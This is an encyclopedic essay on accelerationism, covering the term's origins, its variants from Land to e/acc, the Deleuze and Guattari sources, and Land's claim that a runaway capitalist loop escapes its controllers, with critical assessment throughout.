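# Accelerationism in AI Debate: Control, Governance and the Case for Going Faster

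## What accelerationism means, and what it says about control

Accelerationism is a family of views about a self-reinforcing process in which technology makes markets grow, markets fund more technology, and the cycle speeds up. Some accelerationists think people should intensify this process, others think nobody can hold it back, and many think both. The idea began among French philosophers in the 1970s. Nick Land, a British philosopher, recast it in the 1990s, and since 2022 a movement around the technology industry has used the name in its campaign to develop artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as possible. People who accept the label disagree about a great deal, including whether capitalism should survive the process and whether governments have any role in it.

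### Where the word came from

Roger Zelazny's 1967 novel *Lord of Light* is set on a planet where the crew of a colony ship have made themselves gods. They control a technological form of reincarnation and keep everyone else at a medieval level of technology. The hero, Sam, is the last "Accelerationist", which in the novel means someone who wants to give technology to the masses.

The word "accelerationism" entered philosophy as a criticism. Benjamin Noys, a British critical theorist, proposed it in the blog post *Accelerationism* (20 October 2008), "unless someone out there proposed it w/o my knowledge". He used it for a radical version of *la politique du pire*, the politics of making things worse, which holds that if capitalism produces the forces that will dissolve it, its opponents should push capitalism further. His examples included the critic Roland Barthes, who thought the only escape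 from the alienation of present-day society was "to retreat ahead of it", and the media theorists Alexander Galloway and Eugene Thacker, who wanted to "push through to the other side". Noys opposed this position and sided with Walter Benjamin, who answered Marx's image of revolutions as the locomotives of history by suggesting that they might be humanity reaching for the emergency brake.

Noys used the term again in his 2010 book *The Persistence of the Negative*. That June, the blog Marginal Utility (2010) quoted him on the term and described it as a variant on "heightening the contradictions", the old Marxist hope that worse conditions will bring the revolution sooner. Many readers still understand the word this way. Maya B. Kronic, who edited the 2014 anthology *#Accelerate* with Armen Avanessian, calls this reading a misconception and denies that any accelerationist author has advocated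 such a thing. But Noys himself summarized the position in 2008 as "the worse the better", so the reading dates back to the term's coinage, whether or not it is a misconception.

Noys (2014), in *Malign Velocities*, admits that he had read Zelazny's novel and attributes the echo in his own term to the unconscious. By then, some of the people he was arguing against had adopted the label. Xenogothic, in *Nowhere Fast* (2023), calls the term "promiscuous" and complains that even many self-described accelerationists do not know what it claims. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, defines accelerationists as people who embrace technology and abstract thinking "to punch through to a postcapitalist future", and concedes that few of them remain. His definition excludes the technologists who now use the word most loudly, since they do not want to move past capitalism. All the philosophical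 and technological uses of the word still share the idea of a runaway process.

### Negative and positive feedback

Land explained that process in terms of cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. His short 2017 essay *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* starts with two devices, the thermostat and the steam engine governor. Both work by negative feedback, measuring how far a system has drifted from a set point and pushing it back.

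Suppose a room is 8 degrees too warm and the thermostat halves the error at each step. The error falls to 4 degrees, then 2, then 1, and after ten steps it is under a hundredth of a degree. Positive feedback works the other way, because each change produces more of the same change. A process that grows 10 percent a step goes from 100 to 110, then 121, then 133, and it reaches about 195 at the seventh step. So it doubles in roughly seven steps, and after fifty it stands at more than a hundred times its starting value. One formula covers both cases. If *d* is the size of the deviation, then at each step

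*d*(next) = *k* × *d*(now),

with *k* = 0.5 for the thermostat and *k* = 1.1 for the runaway. Any value of *k* between 0 and 1 brings the system home, and any value above 1 carries it away.

Real systems usually contain loops of both kinds, and the outcome depends on which is stronger. If a deviation grows 10 percent a step and a controller can remove at most 1 degree a step, the break-even point is 10 degrees. At 8 degrees, growth adds 0.8 and the controller removes 1, so the deviation shrinks to 7.8 and keeps shrinking. At 12 degrees, growth adds 1.2 and the controller still removes only 1, so the deviation keeps growing. Delay matters too. If the controller starts seven steps late, an 8-degree deviation that it could have corrected at the start will have grown to more than 15 degrees, which is too large for it to correct.

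This toy case shows what a claim of runaway has to establish. A self-reinforcing loop runs away only if no brake is strong and quick enough to stop it and it doesn't exhaust what feeds it, as a fire does. Land's candidate for the loop is the modern economy, in which commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process". He calls the movement of escape deterritorialization, a word he takes from the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who used it for the loosening of fixed codes, roles and attachments. Their companion term, reterritorialization, covers the ways in which states, families or markets fix again what came loose, and it roughly corresponds to the brake. Land acknowledges such compensations but thinks they merely slow the main process. He doesn't estimate how strong they are or how fast the loop runs, the two quantities that determined the outcome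 in the example above.

### Control, regulation and governance

"Govern" and "cybernetics" both come from the Greek *kybernan*, to steer a ship. "Govern" reached English through the Latin *gubernare*, while the mathematician Norbert Wiener went back to the Greek for "cybernetics" in the 1940s. Arguments about AI quickly go wrong when people treat every kind of steering as the same thing, though the shared root makes that tempting.

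Control means keeping a system within chosen limits by detecting departures and correcting them. A thermostat does this, and so does an engineer who notices that an AI system has begun to act outside its task and shuts it down. Regulation applies a similar process to people and firms. A regulator sets standards, checks whether firms comply, and changes their behaviour where they do not. Governance is the broadest of the three terms, covering all the rules, institutions and norms by which a society steers an activity, including statutes, a company's internal policy, an insurer's conditions and a profession's standards of decency.

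A society can have one of these without another. Nobody controls a hurricane, but building codes and evacuation plans govern much of its effect on a town. A laboratory can keep its own model under tight control even when no law requires it. A parliament can regulate in great detail a system that its makers cannot correct.

The complaint that "AI is out of control" is therefore ambiguous. It may mean that engineers cannot correct a particular system. AI safety researchers call the severe form of this "loss of control", in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The complaint may also mean that the law has fallen behind the technology, which scholars of regulation call the pacing problem. Or it may mean that no one decides how fast the industry moves, which is much closer to what Land has in mind. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily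 evidence for the others. Companies might still build machines that obey their operators even if no one sets the industry's pace, and close state supervision of the industry might not prevent a single machine from escaping its operators.

### "Through" and "beyond"

In *Malign Velocities*, Noys describes the strategy as accelerating "through and beyond capitalism". Accelerationists use the two prepositions for different ideas, and "beyond" has come to mean beyond anyone's control as well as beyond capitalism.

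"Through" is the idea that the way out of the process's problems is to go further into the process. Land quotes an early instance, Marx's 1848 speech on free trade. Marx thought tariffs were conservative and free trade was destructive. He expected free trade to break up the old nationalities and drive the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme, which would hasten the social revolution. He wanted that revolution, and he told his audience that he was voting for free trade for that reason alone. This is advice, and it can fail at any step. Free trade might make workers richer and calmer, or the conflict might end in something worse than what came before. The argument also needs an audience with a choice to make, and Marx's listeners could have chosen to support tariffs.

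"Beyond" is the idea that the process leaves its controllers behind. Land writes, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." Noys reports that Land and his circle expected capital, by loosening every bond, to produce a force that even capital could no longer contain. This is a prediction, not an instruction, and a person who believes it may be delighted or appalled. Many people who fear losing control of AI take the possibility as seriously as Land does, and see it as a reason to slow down while that is still possible.

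Someone who believes both that nobody can control the process and that people should speed it up must explain how the two ideas fit together. If nothing anyone does can alter the process, urging people to speed it up is as pointless as urging them to slow it down. One reply is that people can influence it in only one direction, as someone may be able to push a rolling boulder faster but not stop it. Another is that people still have some control but are losing it, and Land comes close to this when he writes that the time available for decisions is shrinking. Either reply makes the two ideas consistent, but an accelerationist still needs a reason to speed the process up. That requires a claim about value, that the outcome will be good or at least better than staying where we are, and the variants of accelerationism differ most in the claim they add.

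### The variants

Since the late 2010s, violent white supremacists have also called themselves accelerationists, though they have little in common with the philosophers and technologists who use the name. They hope to bring on social collapse through murder and sabotage. Noys likens their method to the "strategy of tension" of 1970s Italy, when far-right militants used violence to invite an authoritarian response.

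Land's accelerationism, which critics and some supporters call right accelerationism (R/acc), identifies the runaway loop with capitalism. On this view, capital is whatever feeds the acceleration, politics can at best slow it, and it leads to machine intelligence. Land writes as though people ought to side with the process, but he mainly argues that it is beyond human control, whether or not anyone supports it.

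The founding text of left accelerationism is the *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, published by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams in 2013. The *Manifesto* proposes that the left take over the technology and infrastructure capitalism has built and use them, through collective planning, to create a society after capitalism. Srnicek and Williams wanted to go through capitalism toward a chosen goal, and they insisted that acceleration must be navigational, which brings back the idea of someone steering. Land objects that they can distinguish their position only by artificially separating technological acceleration from capitalism. His objection is weaker than it sounds because he defines capital as anything that reliably accelerates society, so a planned economy that innovated quickly would count as capitalist too. A plainer difficulty is that steering and going faster are different aims,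 and people who are serious about where they are going will sometimes want to slow down. Left accelerationism has faded as a movement, as both Land and Noys say, though they agree on little.

Unconditional accelerationism (u/acc) arose around 2017 among younger writers online who rejected both the left and right camps. They hold that no political agent directs acceleration, so no political programme follows from it. They call the practical consequence "anti-praxis", which critics have read as a grand way of recommending idleness. Xenogothic, in *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, rejects that reading, attributes "Do nothing" to Land, and points to Deleuze's demand that people make themselves worthy of the process. Of all the variants, u/acc takes "beyond" most literally. It leaves individuals to decide how to live within a process they do not steer, and proposes nothing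 that a legislature could enact.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began in 2022, and its name plays on effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Its adherents want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose restraints on it. Noys describes their aim as spreading consciousness, human or whatever replaces it, throughout the universe, and says e/acc borrows from Land and science fiction. Land coldly predicts that humanity will be a temporary host. E/acc is more hopeful and makes accelerationism a recommendation again, promising a desirable future and asking people to help build it.

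Policy accelerationism is the view, held in government and industry, that AI should spread quickly under few binding rules. It requires no philosophy. A finance minister may hold it for the sake of growth, a general because a rival state is building the same systems, and a chief executive because rules cost money. None of them has to believe in a runaway loop, and the general assumes that a state can still direct the technology to its own ends, which Land would deny. People who hold this view may still accept some restraints, such as liability after an accident or security rules for the most dangerous systems, but they want developers to proceed without asking permission first.

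## "Accelerate the process": the French sources

Accelerationists take most of their favourite quotations from three books published in France between 1972 and 1976. The books followed May 1968, when student revolts and a general strike shook the French government for a few weeks and then subsided. They examine why capitalism kept absorbing its opponents and whether any way out of it remained. Deleuze and Guattari gave the most influential answer. Guattari was a left-wing militant who worked at La Borde, an experimental psychiatric clinic.

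### Desire as production

Deleuze and Guattari's argument in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) starts from the claim that desire makes real things. They complain that philosophers since Plato have mostly treated desire as a lack, so that to want something is to be without it. Psychoanalysts kept that view and added that desire by itself makes only fantasies, which stand in for the missing object.

For Deleuze and Guattari, the appetite for a Sunday roast is part of an arrangement of animals, ovens, relatives and habits, and it helps to keep that arrangement going. People learn to want the roast by taking part, whereas on the usual account hunger comes first, and farms, kitchens and markets exist to satisfy it. Deleuze and Guattari call such arrangements desiring-machines and mean the term literally, since a machine for them is anything that cuts into a flow, as a baby's mouth cuts into a flow of milk.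 It follows that what a society produces and what its members desire are the same process seen at different scales, with no private world of wishes alongside the economy.

On this view, society organizes lack. In a market economy, the dominant class creates want amid plenty, so that people fear going without even when the shops are full. But a starving body lacks food however society is arranged, and Deleuze and Guattari dismiss this objection too quickly, insisting that needs derive from desire without arguing the point further. Their account is more convincing about why people want particular foods than about why they need to eat.

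Deleuze and Guattari care about this point for political reasons. They agree with the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich, who had argued that under certain conditions the masses wanted fascism and were not simply tricked into it. If he is right, telling people where their interests lie won't free them, and a revolution has to change what they want.

### From the wedding pig to the supermarket

They think every society has to channel these flows of desire, and that most have done it with codes. When a village kills a pig for a wedding, for example, custom might determine who kills it, which relative gets which cut and who may not eat. The meat ties people to their kin, the land and the calendar.

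Then a trader puts a price on the pork. Anyone with the money can now buy any cut on any day, so you can no longer tell from a plate of pork who is a cousin. Deleuze and Guattari call this decoding, meaning that the code is removed, not deciphered. Deterritorialization goes with it, as when a stranger buys the field, the villagers leave for the city, and the pigs eat feed from another continent. The two terms overlap heavily in the book and often appear together.

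Following Marx, Deleuze and Guattari date capitalism from the meeting of two loosened flows: money that can buy anything, and workers who have lost their land and have only their labour to sell. Either flow could have existed without the other. Ancient Rome had private land, great fortunes, production for sale and dispossessed producers, but it developed a slave economy. The meeting was therefore an accident of history, which makes it hard to cite Deleuze and Guattari in support of the view that the whole process was bound to happen.

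In place of a code, capitalism has what Deleuze and Guattari call an axiomatic, a set of rules that handles quantities regardless of what they are quantities of. The village code laid down what the pig was for, whereas a meat company only needs a price that covers its costs and leaves a profit. An axiomatic is easy to extend. When workers organized, governments and employers added rules for unions and wages, and the system carried on. Deleuze and Guattari think capitalism absorbed even the shock of the Russian Revolution this way.

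What comes loose is also tied down again, a process Deleuze and Guattari call reterritorialization. The supermarket puts a picture of a farmhouse on its pork. Governments reserve the names of regional hams for local producers and subsidize the nation's farmers, and families eat store-bought "traditional" dinners. Deleuze and Guattari describe such revivals as archaisms with a perfectly current function. Many of these revivals are harmless, but the two also consider the fascist state capitalism's most extreme attempt at reterritorialization.

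Deleuze and Guattari doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the loosening from the tying down. They also claim that the two grow together. The more capitalism deterritorializes, the harder bureaucracies and police forces work to reterritorialize, and the more of the economic surplus they absorb. The controller in the earlier temperature example had a fixed strength. If its strength instead grew with the deviation, so that each step added 10 percent to the deviation and the controller removed 12 percent of it, the deviation would shrink by 2 percent a step, whether it stood at 8 degrees or at 800. Deleuze and Guattari offer no such figures, and they don't think capitalism ever settles down. They think it keeps overcoming its limits and meeting them again on a larger scale. But if the controls on capitalism grow along with it, going faster may not be enough to escape them.

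### The passage

The famous lines close a long discussion of money, profit and the state. Deleuze and Guattari ask which path is revolutionary, and then whether one exists at all.

Deleuze and Guattari first consider withdrawal from the world market, which Samir Amin, an Egyptian Marxist economist, was recommending to Third World countries because he thought unequal trade kept them poor. They dismiss his advice in half a sentence as a revival of the fascist "economic solution", presumably with the self-sufficiency drives of the 1930s in mind. This is closer to an insult than an argument, because a former colony withdrawing from unequal trade is not in the position of Mussolini's Italy. Elsewhere in the book they argue more convincingly that a country on the periphery that turns in on itself reterritorializes, under state socialism or a local despot. They also expect little from capturing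 the state, since a socialist government still has to extract a surplus and accumulate capital, and a bureaucracy ends up taking the place of the bourgeoisie.

The other possibility is to go in the opposite direction, further into "the movement of the market, of decoding and deterritorialization". They suggest that the flows may not yet be loose enough. The answer would then be to "accelerate the process", as Nietzsche put it, because "we haven't seen anything yet".

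The passage is tentative for a founding text. It contains five questions and a "perhaps" before it reaches Nietzsche, and in its only flat assertion, that nobody has seen anything yet, Deleuze and Guattari admit they do not know where the path leads. They do not explain who should accelerate what, or how, and their next section opens with capitalism's relation to writing. Later in the book they declare more boldly that "one can never go far enough in the direction of deterritorialization", but by then they are discussing art, science and madness as well as markets, and they hope for a "new earth" at the end of the process.

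Deleuze and Guattari's wording does not separate two meanings of "the process": the market, and desire breaking free of the market. On the first reading, they are recommending more commerce, which by their own account will also strengthen the forces that tie things down. On the second, they are recommending something that capitalism obstructs. Most of the book favours the second reading, since it contrasts the flows that capitalism organizes with the flows that break out, and the machine's servants with those who sabotage it. Deleuze and Guattari also deny that capitalists reliably promote technology. They argue that firms adopt an invention when it promises a profit, often long after it has become workable, a complaint that left accelerationists would revive. Land took the market reading much further than they did.

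Early readers saw how odd the proposal was for the French left. The journal *Semiotext(e)* devoted a 1977 issue, also titled *Anti-Oedipus*, to the book and presented it as a gamble on finding revolutionary prospects in capitalism's strong points as well as its weak ones. That meant looking to the United States, where most French Marxists did not expect to find any.

### What Nietzsche and Marx wanted speed for

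Deleuze and Guattari gave no reference for the words they took from Nietzsche. Pasquinelli, in *Code Surplus Value and the Augmented Intellect*, thinks they had good reasons for omitting it, and a reader who looks up the source can guess one of them.

*The strong of the future* (Obsolete Capitalism, 2015) traces the words to a note of autumn 1887 that Nietzsche never published. His sister and his friend Peter Gast later printed it as number 898 of *The Will to Power*. The process in the note is the levelling of Europeans into a single mediocre type. In Walter Kaufmann's translation it is "the great process that cannot be obstructed: one should even hasten it". Nietzsche did not admire the result, but he wanted to hasten the levelling because he thought it would supply the base for a new aristocracy. A levelled population would need something to justify its existence, he thought, and would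 find this in serving a "higher sovereign species" that stood on top of it. The members of this species would have beauty, courage and every luxury, and no use for ordinary morality.

The verb reached Deleuze and Guattari through Pierre Klossowski, a writer and translator who dedicated his 1969 book on Nietzsche to Deleuze. As Obsolete Capitalism points out, Klossowski translated it as *accélérer*, where Kaufmann has "hasten". Klossowski also read the note as describing an economic mechanism that had turned society into its instrument, which makes the move from levelled Europeans to world markets less abrupt. Deleuze had also written his own study of Nietzsche, *Nietzsche and Philosophy*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Deleuze and the Accelerationsists* (2014) stresses that book's influence and discusses the dispute over whether anyone can build a left accelerationism on such foundations.

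Marx's 1848 speech on free trade has the same structure but the opposite goal. Much of it attacks the free traders' promise that cheap bread would make workers better off. Marx thought employers would cut wages as bread got cheaper. He therefore recommended a policy that he expected to hurt workers, for the sake of a society without classes, while Nietzsche wanted to hasten equality for the sake of a society with a sharper division of rank than before. Each man could have endorsed the other's call to accelerate but not his reason for it, and the decision to accelerate did not determine which kind of society would result.

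### Lyotard and Baudrillard

In *Libidinal Economy* (1974), the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard replied that Deleuze and Guattari had not gone far enough. They still pictured desire as a force outside capitalism that capitalism exploited and people could turn to for help. Lyotard thought there was no such outside, and that the only desire available was the one already at work in wages, credit and trade.

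Lyotard drew a notorious conclusion from this about the industrial workers of England. He wrote that they "enjoyed the mad destruction of their organic body which was indeed imposed upon them", and that they also enjoyed the break-up of their villages and families. He meant *jouissance*, a pleasure so intense that it is hard to tell from pain. Lyotard concedes that the workers had no choice about the work, but denies that they were only victims of it. The long campaigns for a shorter working day count against him. He could answer that people may fight what they also enjoy, but then it is hard to see what evidence would refute the claim. He lost most of his friends on the left over the passage, and later called the work his "evil book".

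Jean Baudrillard, a sociologist, accused all three of nostalgia. In *Symbolic Exchange and Death* (1976) he argued that desire offers no way out, because capitalism can put a value on anything people desire. He looked to older gift economies, in which a gift is also a challenge that the recipient must answer or lose face. He thought death was the one challenge capitalism could not answer with an equivalent. Noys points out that this puts Baudrillard at some distance from accelerationism proper, since he rejected the faith in production that he found in the others. In his account, the loss of meaning speeds up and the system collapses inward, whereas the others expected it to burst. Lyotard had already answered an earlier version of Baudrillard's argument, saying that capitalist exchange held as much intensity as any gift.

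### A politics of the worst?

Noys first charged these writers with wanting to make things worse, and Kronic replied that none of them advised it. Deleuze and Guattari's text supports Kronic, since they ask for looser flows and never suggest cutting wages or lengthening hours so that people will revolt. Lyotard describes misery in a way many readers found unforgivable, but he doesn't prescribe more of it. Marx's speech on free trade is harder to defend against the charge, because he backed a policy that he expected to lower wages. Yet Marx didn't oppose improvement, as Noys himself stresses. He welcomed the workers' struggle for a shorter day and never argued that factories should get worse.

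This reply does not answer another of Noys's objections. He accepts that Deleuze and Guattari wanted to bring about capitalism's meltdown, not strengthen it, but asks how more of the same process could do that. Accelerationists answer that capital will collapse if people reproduce its tendencies intensely enough. Noys thinks they will only get more capitalism. Marx thought people had to struggle through the destruction of old ways to reach a just society, and he and Engels allowed that the struggle might fail and end in the common ruin of the contending classes. On Noys's account, the French writers kept the destruction but relied on speed where Marx had relied on organized people.

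The timing also bothers Noys. These celebrations of capitalism's excessive power came out during the oil crisis and the break with gold, at the start of a long slowdown in the rich economies. He credits the books with some foresight, because finance and computing did speed up afterwards. But the result was the market politics of Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, and capitalism remained strong. Its survival over the past fifty years leaves the burden of argument with those who say that acceleration leads to meltdown, though it doesn't prove that meltdown is impossible. *Anti-Oedipus* offers them no mechanism, only the hope that the flows will eventually outrun whatever constrains them.

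### Second thoughts

Deleuze and Guattari were more cautious than the famous passage suggests. Already in *Anti-Oedipus*, they distinguish schizophrenia as a process, by which they mean decoding pushed to its limit, from the broken patient in a hospital. The patient appears when the process halts, becomes a goal in itself, or runs on endlessly in a void. Acceleration for its own sake seems to fall under the last two.

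In *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), the sequel, Deleuze and Guattari turned this into practical advice. They use "strata" for the layers that hold a life together, including the body as a working organism, shared meanings and a stable sense of self. They still aim to loosen these layers, but they warn against "wildly destratifying". Throwing the strata into a suicidal collapse, they argue, is worse than staying organized and obedient, because the strata then come back heavier than before. A village that lost its customs, land and market in a single year, for example, might end up taking grain from a warlord. Deleuze and Guattari recommend using a fine file rather than a sledgehammer, and advise keeping a foothold in the existing order, trying out what it allows and holding on to enough of the old self to start again each morning.

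Their view of fascism also changed. In 1972 they had presented it as a huge effort to tie things down. By 1980, drawing on the urban theorist Paul Virilio, they also saw in it an escape that had turned into a passion for destruction. They could therefore no longer treat speed as an antidote to fascism. If loosening has to be done in the right dose, it requires a form of control, because somebody has to watch the effects and adjust the dose.

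Ten years later, Deleuze raised a different difficulty in a short essay, "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990). Michel Foucault had described a disciplinary society in which people passed through a series of enclosures: the family, the school, the barracks or factory, and for some the hospital or prison. Each enclosure worked like a mould, giving the people inside a fixed shape. Deleuze thought these institutions were in crisis and that something more fluid was replacing them. He called it control and described it as modulation, a mould that continually changes its own shape. In his account, pay varies with performance instead of following a standard wage, training never ends, and debt replaces confinement as the typical person's condition.

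Deleuze borrows an example from Guattari, who imagined a city where everyone uses an electronic card to open the doors of their own building, street and district. On some days, or between certain hours, the card might not work. The computer that tracks where everyone is and decides what will open matters more than the barrier. Food delivery now works in a similar way. A works canteen served the same dinner at the same time to people who could not leave the site. Without confining anyone, a delivery company can change the price by the hour, score each courier after each trip and use the score to assign the next order.

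Acceleration may tighten control, which is a problem for anyone who still hopes to escape by speeding things up. In *Anti-Oedipus*, the state has to stop the flows from breaking loose, so a faster flow at least looks like a threat to it. In the society the "Postscript" describes, however, the controller uses the movement of people, money and data. More movement provides more information, and faster information shortens the delay before a correction.

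Deleuze does not show that it must. His essay sketches a tendency in a few pages, and a flood of data can overwhelm a controller as well as inform one. He also describes control over individuals, which can exist without control over the whole. A delivery company may direct its couriers minute by minute while nobody controls the competition that forces the company to keep speeding up. Land looked for his runaway process in that kind of competition.

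## Nick Land's argument that the process escapes its controllers

Land first made his case in the early 1990s, as a philosophy lecturer at the University of Warwick, and put it far more plainly in his 2017 essay. The early versions are hard to read. "Circuitries" (1992) opens in verse, and "Machinic Desire" (1993) with a scene from the film *Blade Runner*. Land gave "Meltdown" as a talk at a Warwick conference in May 1994. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher*, he spoke softly and haltingly, and began with a story in which "a technocapital singularity" captures the Earth. All three texts are collected in Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011).

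In 1995 Land and Sadie Plant, another Warwick philosopher, set up the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), which mixed philosophy with fiction, the occult and the digital culture of the time. The theorist Mark Fisher was a member. The philosopher Vincent Lê writes in his Aeon essay *The no-human future* (2026) that the group's sleepless, drug-fuelled habits became part of Land's legend. Land resigned from Warwick in 1998, and the group lasted until 2003, according to Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023). The group published "Meltdown" in 1997, but the argument predates the CCRU.

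Land mixes argument with science fiction and never numbers his premises. Put together, the three early texts and the 2017 essay give something like this:

1. Modernity is a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry drive each other on.
2. The institutions of control, from the family to the state, work by negative feedback, which holds things where they are.
3. As the circuit tightens, it depends less on anything outside itself and becomes autonomous.
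4. As the process speeds up, people have less and less time to decide anything together.
5. Control therefore fails, and calls to act arrive too late.

The last step follows from the other four only if the process gains strength or speed faster than its controllers do, which Land usually asserts without argument.

### A loop that redesigns itself

Positive feedback is often a fault in engineered systems. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, for example, the sound grows to a howl and stops growing only when the amplifier reaches full power. In "Circuitries", Land quotes the philosopher Kenneth Sayre, who warned that unchecked positive feedback destroys the system in which it occurs. If that were always true, premise 1 would describe a breakdown rather than an escape.

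Land replies that Sayre has noticed only one kind of runaway, the short-range kind, which burns out like the howl. In long-range runaway, the system rebuilds itself as it grows, so it changes before it reaches the limit that would have stopped it. Land gives no worked example, but the early steam engine fits his description. Mine owners used steam engines to pump water out of coal mines, which let them dig deeper and produce more coal. Cheap coal made more engines worth running, and engineers learned to build better ones as they built more. The improved engines eventually drove mills and locomotives, so the loop no longer depended on flooded mines.

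He and Plant blamed Wiener for hiding this possibility. In their essay "Cyberpositive", first presented at a 1992 symposium on drug culture, they complained that Wiener treated positive feedback as mere amplification, an increase in one quantity on a fixed scale. The music critic Simon Reynolds, quoted in Aphelis' *Cyberpositive*, says that they reversed Wiener's preferences by valuing runaway feedback over stability.

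Land can use this distinction to answer the objection that all real feedback loops meet limits. A fixed limit stops only a loop that keeps consuming the same thing, and industry has repeatedly switched to something else. But each switch required a substitute that people could find and afford, and past luck with coal and oil doesn't guarantee that they will find another. Land's argument also doesn't require endless growth. A forest fire eventually runs out of trees, but it can burn down a town before then. Similarly, a process can escape its controllers if it outruns them before it reaches its limit, so proving that growth must eventually end doesn't refute him.

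Human desire may be another limit on the process. In remarks on Land and the philosopher Ray Brassier, which synthetic zerØ posted in 2017, the cultural theorist Steven Shaviro rejects the common idea that desire is infinite. If people can have enough, a loop that depends on their wanting more could eventually stop.

Land had already responded to this in "Machinic Desire". He thinks "greed" is the wrong word for what drives capital, since it turns an impersonal process into a character flaw. His example is an investor trying to double 10 billion dollars. Nothing the investor could buy explains the effort, so Land concludes that the investor is working as a component of capital's expansion. This is persuasive about investors, and more so about pension funds, which have no appetites, but less so about customers. Firms can sell to one another for a while, but if households stopped wanting more,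 most of those firms would need another source of demand.

### The human security system

Land calls the controllers the Human Security System. He uses the phrase in "Circuitries", in his reading of a 1947 text by the French poet and dramatist Antonin Artaud. Artaud described an America that would go to war to protect its factories from every competitor. Land took this as a forecast of a worldwide order under American leadership, and he soon broadened the term to cover far more than foreign policy.

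By the time of "Machinic Desire," the term covers everything that keeps human life in a recognizable form. Authority runs from public institutions through the family to the individual self, and each level copies the one above it, with a boundary to defend and a centre that gives orders. The system has one law, Land writes: "the outside must pass by way of the inside." New things may enter only on terms that the existing order already understands. For instance, a migrant needs papers, and a new machine needs a legally liable owner. An artificial intelligence would have to enter as a tool or a product.

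Drawing on Freud, Land thinks the human security system is weak from the inside. Freud imagined a simple organism with a hard outer layer that shields it from the world but not from its own drives. Land treats the state as the same kind of organism. Customs officers can stop a crate at the border, but they can't stop citizens from wanting what is in it. On this account, capital works through what people want, so it does not have to attack the system from outside.

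Under Premise 2, all of this counts as negative feedback. "Machinic Desire" classifies every process as either reterritorializing or deterritorializing.

The sorting is too clean, because governments have also fed the loop by funding laboratories, granting patents, building railways and borrowing heavily to win wars. In "Meltdown", Land praises China's Special Economic Zones as places where top-down direction was melting away, but the Chinese government created those zones, drew their boundaries and chose which rules to relax inside them to see what would happen. Land could reply that the party was carried along by a process it did not understand and would later regret. That may be true, but he would need evidence from what happened afterwards, since the zones began as policy.

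Fisher, who had also been part of the CCRU, argued in "Terminator vs Avatar" (2012) that Land had lost Deleuze and Guattari's main insight, that capitalism breaks down social ties and reimposes them at the same time. In Fisher's view, capital needs nation, family and personal identity to keep going, so it will not eventually discard them.

The young Land had thought something similar. In a 1988 essay on Kant and apartheid, he argued that rich societies need labour and trade from outside but refuse to admit outsiders as equals, so capitalism reinforces nationality and race even as it loosens old ties. In Verso Books' *On Nick Land*, McKenzie Wark quotes his description of an enlightened society as one that wants to keep "expanding indefinitely while reproducing itself as the same". Within five years he had come to treat a society's effort to stay the same as friction slowing the expansion.

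Land's best defence is in the 2017 essay, where he says that deterritorialization corresponds to "uncompensated capitalism". He leaves out the compensation to isolate the underlying drive, as a physicist might ignore air resistance to study gravity. The method is legitimate, but to predict whether the process escapes its controllers, Land would have to include the forces that slow it.

In "Meltdown" he did make a prediction about those brakes. He claimed that the welfare and security states of the twentieth century had "slid into irreversible crisis in the 1980s", and predicted that welfare would decay and governments would rot from within. More than thirty years later, the governments of most rich countries still take and spend a larger share of national income than they did in 1960. They may spend it badly, and a large state can be weak, but they do not seem to have stopped acting as a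 brake.

### Capital as artificial intelligence

Land thinks artificial intelligence began to emerge through the economy before engineers built it, whereas most people think engineers build it and then release it into the economy. In "Machinic Desire" he describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space", which has to assemble itself from what its human opponents provide. "Meltdown" says more briefly that AI "arrives itself" before it arrives in the lab.

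Land's idea of an invasion from the future is more plausible when read as a claim that an expected future can guide the present. Investors act today on profits they expect in ten years, so they may build a factory for a market that does not exist yet, and the factory then helps to create that market. This influence works only through people's expectations, which are often wrong. Land's circle were also fascinated by fictions that help to make themselves true, which they called hyperstitions.

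The more serious part of the claim resembles an argument by Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), Hayek asked how an economy can use facts that no single person knows. Suppose a tin mine closes. The price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it or switch to another metal. Hardly any of them know that the mine has closed, but they only need to know the price. No planner could have collected all the local knowledge behind their adjustments. Land makes a similar point when he calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the productive infrastructure and compares removing them from an economy to removing the cortex from a worker. He does not cite Hayek in "Machinic Desire", which mostly refers to Freud and to Deleuze and Guattari, but he has since discussed where he agrees and disagrees with the Austrian economists in Lê's *A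 Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*.

Land goes well beyond Hayek. He treats the market's ability to solve problems as an intelligence in its own right, and expects this intelligence to get rid of the people who take part in the market. Calling a market intelligent is partly a choice of words, since an ant colony also solves problems without a central planner. But the prediction that it will get rid of people is a factual claim, and Hayek gives it no support. In his example, the price would have nothing to summarize without the manufacturers' knowledge. One manufacturer knows that aluminium will do for a certain can, and another knows that only tin will do for a certain solder.

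Borrowing Hayek for a theory of runaway raises a further problem. When tin is scarce, its price rises, buyers cut back, producers dig more, and the shortage eases. This best-understood part of the market's intelligence is negative feedback, like a thermostat's, which premise 2 assigned to the other side. Land was aware of the difficulty, or at least of the economics behind it. In "Meltdown" he says that the economics of equilibrium is giving way to models with increasing returns and lock-in, where a firm that gets ahead finds it easier to get further ahead. He can then say that prices correct small errors while innovation moves the whole system into a new state. This is a reasonable picture of a modern economy, but calling capital a runaway doesn't settle whether correction or innovation prevails.

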